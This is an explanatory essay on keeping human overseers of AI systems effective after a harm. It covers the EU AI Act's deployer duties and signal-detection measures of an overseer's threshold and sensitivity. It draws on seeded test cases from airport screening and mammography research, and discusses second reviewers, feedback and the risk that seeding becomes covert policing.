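Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk AI system in their work, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher).

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Deployers need to check which date now applies to their systems.

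The Act doesn't define "support". The support clearly has to help people oversee the system, which could mean enough time, good tools and access to technical experts. A regulator might also read the term to include help after a harm, since an exhausted overseer can't do the job properly, but the wording doesn't guarantee that. The US railway rule is much more specific and names the events that count and the relief employers must offer.

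Article 26 also leaves out many of the people who need support. A red-teamer who tests a model before release usually works for its developer, not for a deployer, and much content moderation doesn't involve a system that the Act classes as high-risk. These workers have to rely on general workplace law. EU law requires employers to protect employees' health and safety in every aspect of their work, but this duty generally doesn't cover the self-employed.

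## How can a team detect and correct a change in an overseer's judgment?

After a harm, an overseer can rest, talk to a colleague and feel better, but still judge cases differently from before. The team has to find out whether the overseer's judgment has changed, and whether the change is in threshold or sensitivity, because each needs a different remedy.

### Why distress, confidence and flag rates mislead

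Distress is a poor guide to judgment. Burnt-out trainee doctors reported more errors, but a review of clinical records did not confirm the extra ones. Confidence is also a poor guide. In the coding experiment described earlier, average confidence on tasks with a silent defect fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5 after participants had seen their first results. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish the defects they repaired from those they missed. The time spent on each task was more informative. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though part of the difference is the time a repair takes. If an engineer suddenly spends half as long on each command, a manager has a reason to look closer, but no proof that the engineer is missing more problems.

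The logs already contain the flag rate, the share of cases an overseer stops, but a serious change in judgment may barely affect it. When d′ falls from 2 to 1.5 in the earlier example, misses nearly double, but the number of cases the overseer stops falls only from 1,655 to 1,640 out of 10,000.

The flag rate can also change when the overseer's judgment hasn't. If an agent starts moving old databases and proposes more deletions, a good engineer will stop more commands. The rate can also stay steady while the overseer's judgment changes, because people may widen their idea of what is dangerous as danger becomes rarer. *When experience does not promote expertise* describes an experiment in which people became more likely to call purplish dots blue once blue dots were scarce. After a harm, a company will usually try to repair the model. If the repair works, an engineer may start blocking milder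 commands, leaving the flag rate unchanged.

### Measuring judgment with known cases

A seeded case is a test case with a known answer, placed among real ones. Harmless seeded cases reveal false alarms, and harmful ones reveal misses. The table shows what a team would see if the same overseer changed in different ways.

| Change in the overseer | Harmless seeds stopped | Harmful seeds missed |
|---|---|---|
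| None (d′ of 2, threshold of 1.0) | 16% | 16% |
| Threshold falls to 0.5 | 31% | 7% |
| Threshold rises to 1.5 | 7% | 31% |
| d′ falls to 1.5 | 16% | 31% |
| d′ falls to 1.5 and threshold to 0.75 | 23% | 23% |

Misses alone can't separate a higher threshold from a lower d′, but with both kinds of seed the team can calculate each quantity:

threshold = −z(false-alarm rate)

d′ = z(1 − miss rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

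Here z converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.16) is about −1.

Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones into the queue of a hospital's breast-screening service. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers and flagged 20 per cent of the normal cases. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the mammograms showed cancer. They missed 12 per cent of the cancers and flagged 27 per cent of the normal cases.

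By the formulas above, the threshold was about 0.84 and d′ about 1.4 at work, compared with 0.61 and 1.8 in the laboratory. With so few seeded cases, the gap in d′ could be due to chance. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare, with no consistent change in sensitivity. A company therefore can't assume that an engineer's score on a test full of dangerous commands applies to the ordinary queue.

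### Fictional bombs at airports

Airports have the most experience with seeding. A technique called threat image projection adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to between 1 and 4 per cent of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. Under EU rules, screeners who detect too few fictional threats need retraining, and at many airports they must pass a test before they return, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

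Screeners' scores on fictional threats predict how well they detect real ones. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert attempts to get real prohibited items past them. A screener whose detection rate for fictional threats was one standard deviation higher had about 46 per cent higher odds of passing a covert test. Data from fictional threats can also reveal small changes during a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security-research centre, describes a study in which detection fell by 2 per cent after ten minutes of heavy workload.

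Screeners detect fictional threats more often than real ones, however, so a score of 90 per cent does not mean they would find 90 per cent of real bombs. In the 2022 study, screeners judged 34 per cent of the fictional threat images unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. Such images seem to inflate scores only slightly. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, estimated that the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8 per cent instead of 11.7 per cent without badly aligned images.

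Familiarity with the test cases could be a bigger problem when tracking change over time. Buser and colleagues found that detection rates rose over four years, but they could not tell whether screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images. An engineer who has already seen a fake deletion command will spot it the next time, so a team needs fresh cases drawn at random from one large pool.

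The airport data also lack usable false-alarm rates. The system recorded only how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, and many of those contained oversized liquids or electronics that should have been taken out, so a rejection wasn't necessarily a false alarm. Inserting images of whole bags, with and without threats, would solve this, but only where the screener can't see the actual luggage. Engineers who approve commands see only what is on the screen, so an AI company could insert both harmful and harmless test commands from the start.

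### How many cases does it take?

Suppose a team wants to detect a rise in false alarms from 16 to 31 per cent, which is what happens when the overseer's threshold falls from 1.0 to 0.5. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of cases needed in each period:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.16, p₂ is 0.31 and p is their average, 0.235. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, so it detects a real change of this size four times out of five. The team needs about 124 harmless cases from before the event and 124 from after it. To detect the same rise in misses, it needs 124 harmful cases from each period.

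Harmless cases are plentiful, but at a base rate of 1 per cent, a team would need about 12,400 ordinary cases to find 124 harmful ones, and somebody would have to establish whether each case was harmful. An engineer who reviews 200 commands a day would need 62 working days to get through that many for each period. If the company makes 3 per cent of the queue harmful seeds, the engineer sees six a day and reaches 124 in about 21 days.

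Nobody knows when a harm will occur, so the team has to seed cases continuously to have a baseline. Even then, it will detect only large changes in one person's judgment. Detecting a rise from 16 to 20 per cent would take about 1,450 cases before the harm and another 1,450 after it.

### Second reviewers

A second reviewer can limit the damage while the team is still collecting data. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) examined 99,013 Dutch mammograms that two radiologists read independently. The first readers found 616 cancers, and the second readers found another 82. Because the programme recalled every woman whom either reader flagged, the second readers also added 530 false alarms. That is about six and a half false alarms for each extra cancer found, which is worthwhile if missing a cancer is 99 times as bad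 as a false alarm.

The second reviewer should not see the first reviewer's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) reports data on 1.1 million English women. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7 per cent of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8 per cent if they couldn't. After a third reader or a group had settled disagreements, centres recalled 3.96 per cent of women when the second reader was blinded and 4.16 per cent otherwise, with similar cancer detection. Blinding may not explain the whole difference in recalls, since first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded.

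Radiologists' reading accounts for less than a tenth of the €66 cost of a Dutch screening examination. In command approval, reading is most of the work, so a second review of every command could nearly double the cost. If seeding shows that an engineer has become too cautious, a colleague can review only the commands that the engineer stopped. With a threshold of 0.5, that is 3,148 cases in 10,000. This corrects false alarms, but to catch misses the colleague also has to review the commands that the engineer approved.

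### A shared threshold, base rates and feedback

A team can adjust a person's threshold only indirectly, by agreeing on written rules and on acceptable error rates for seeded cases. Deciding doubtful cases as a group also keeps one person's threshold from settling them. Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues, in *Arbitration/consensus meeting, is it worth it?*, audited a weekly meeting at a hospital in Bath. Over 18 months, the meeting considered 395 of 2,673 mammograms, about five a week, and decided not to recall 183 of the women. The audit shows that a group can reduce recalls with modest extra work, but it doesn't show whether those decisions were right, because it doesn't report whether any of the women later proved to have cancer. A whole team may also become too cautious after a harm, which is another reason to keep its old results on seeded cases.

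Showing overseers the base rate takes almost no effort, but the evidence that it works is indirect. People's expectations clearly affect their judgment. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments that tested seven remedies for missing rare targets. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also raised false alarms. The effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen cases. Since observers usually adjust too little when a base rate changes, displaying the rate probably won't be enough on its own.

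Feedback on cases that overseers rightly let through is more promising when they have become too cautious. Caruso and colleagues found that when targets were rare, case-by-case feedback made people even more inclined to let things through, probably because it mostly confirmed that there had been no target. The same feedback would make an overseer who is already too lax even more so. They also cite a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people flag too much. A real harm may have a similar effect, since it is a single, unforgettable piece of feedback about a miss.

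With seeded harmless cases, the team can give this feedback at once because it already knows the answers. A weekly summary would take less work, but Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect from feedback given after a block of cases, and their evidence on this came from only one publication. None of this research tested people who had been involved in a harm.

### Reviewing a decision without knowing the outcome

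Evans and colleagues report that when radiologists re-examine old mammograms, their estimates of how many cancers their colleagues missed range from 10 to 35 per cent. The estimates depend partly on whether the reviewer knows that the woman later had cancer. The same problem affects any inquiry into an approved command, because the reviewers know what the command did.

A team can avoid this by mixing the fatal command with, say, 19 similar ones from the same week and having five colleagues review all 20, with the same information and time limit that the engineer had. If three of the five approve the fatal command, the engineer's miss is better evidence that the task was hard than that the engineer's judgment was poor. This takes 100 reviews. It works only if the colleagues haven't heard about the harm, so a small company may need outside reviewers.

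### Extra work, distress and policing

Seeding takes up engineers' time. If harmful and harmless seeds each make up 3 per cent of the queue, 6 per cent of an engineer's cases are seeds. Much heavier seeding is hard to justify. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested whether one reader with many seeded targets in the queue could do better than two readers without them, for the same total workload. In two laboratory experiments, seeding raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 per cent. It lowered participants' thresholds but did not clearly improve their sensitivity. In the first experiment, participants also took longer to decide that an image was clear, at 22.8 seconds compared with 13.5 under double reading.

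Harmful seeds can expose moderators to more disturbing material. An employer can remove an equal amount of such material from each moderator's queue, use milder violations, and let people decline whole categories. These choices can make the seeds less informative, because a moderator's accuracy with insults may not show how well they recognise abuse. Someone recently involved in a harm shouldn't come across a copy of it without warning. Seeds must also be safe to get wrong. If an engineer approves a fake command, it should not run anywhere, and the system should immediately identify it as fake so that the engineer doesn't go on believing they have deleted more records.

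The hardest objection to answer is that seeding can become covert policing. Buser and colleagues note that some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. If an employer punishes only missed seeds, the overseer's safest strategy is to stop everything, so the test would create the excessive caution it was meant to detect. Observation alone may also have an effect, as *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* cites evidence that people shift their thresholds to avoid mistakes when they know someone is watching.

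Seeding can work even when overseers know about it. All the radiologists in the hospital experiment had consented to take part, yet none reported recognising a seeded case in the normal queue. An employer can likewise tell overseers about the seeding. It can also score both kinds of error, show each person their own results first, and use the results for coaching.

The team should also wait for enough data before acting on anyone's score. Buser and colleagues needed an average of 125 fictional threats per screener for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences. They needed 214 for 0.8, the minimum they recommend when a score has consequences for the screener, and 481 for 0.9. By the same formula, nearly two-thirds of the variation after 30 threats would be due to chance.
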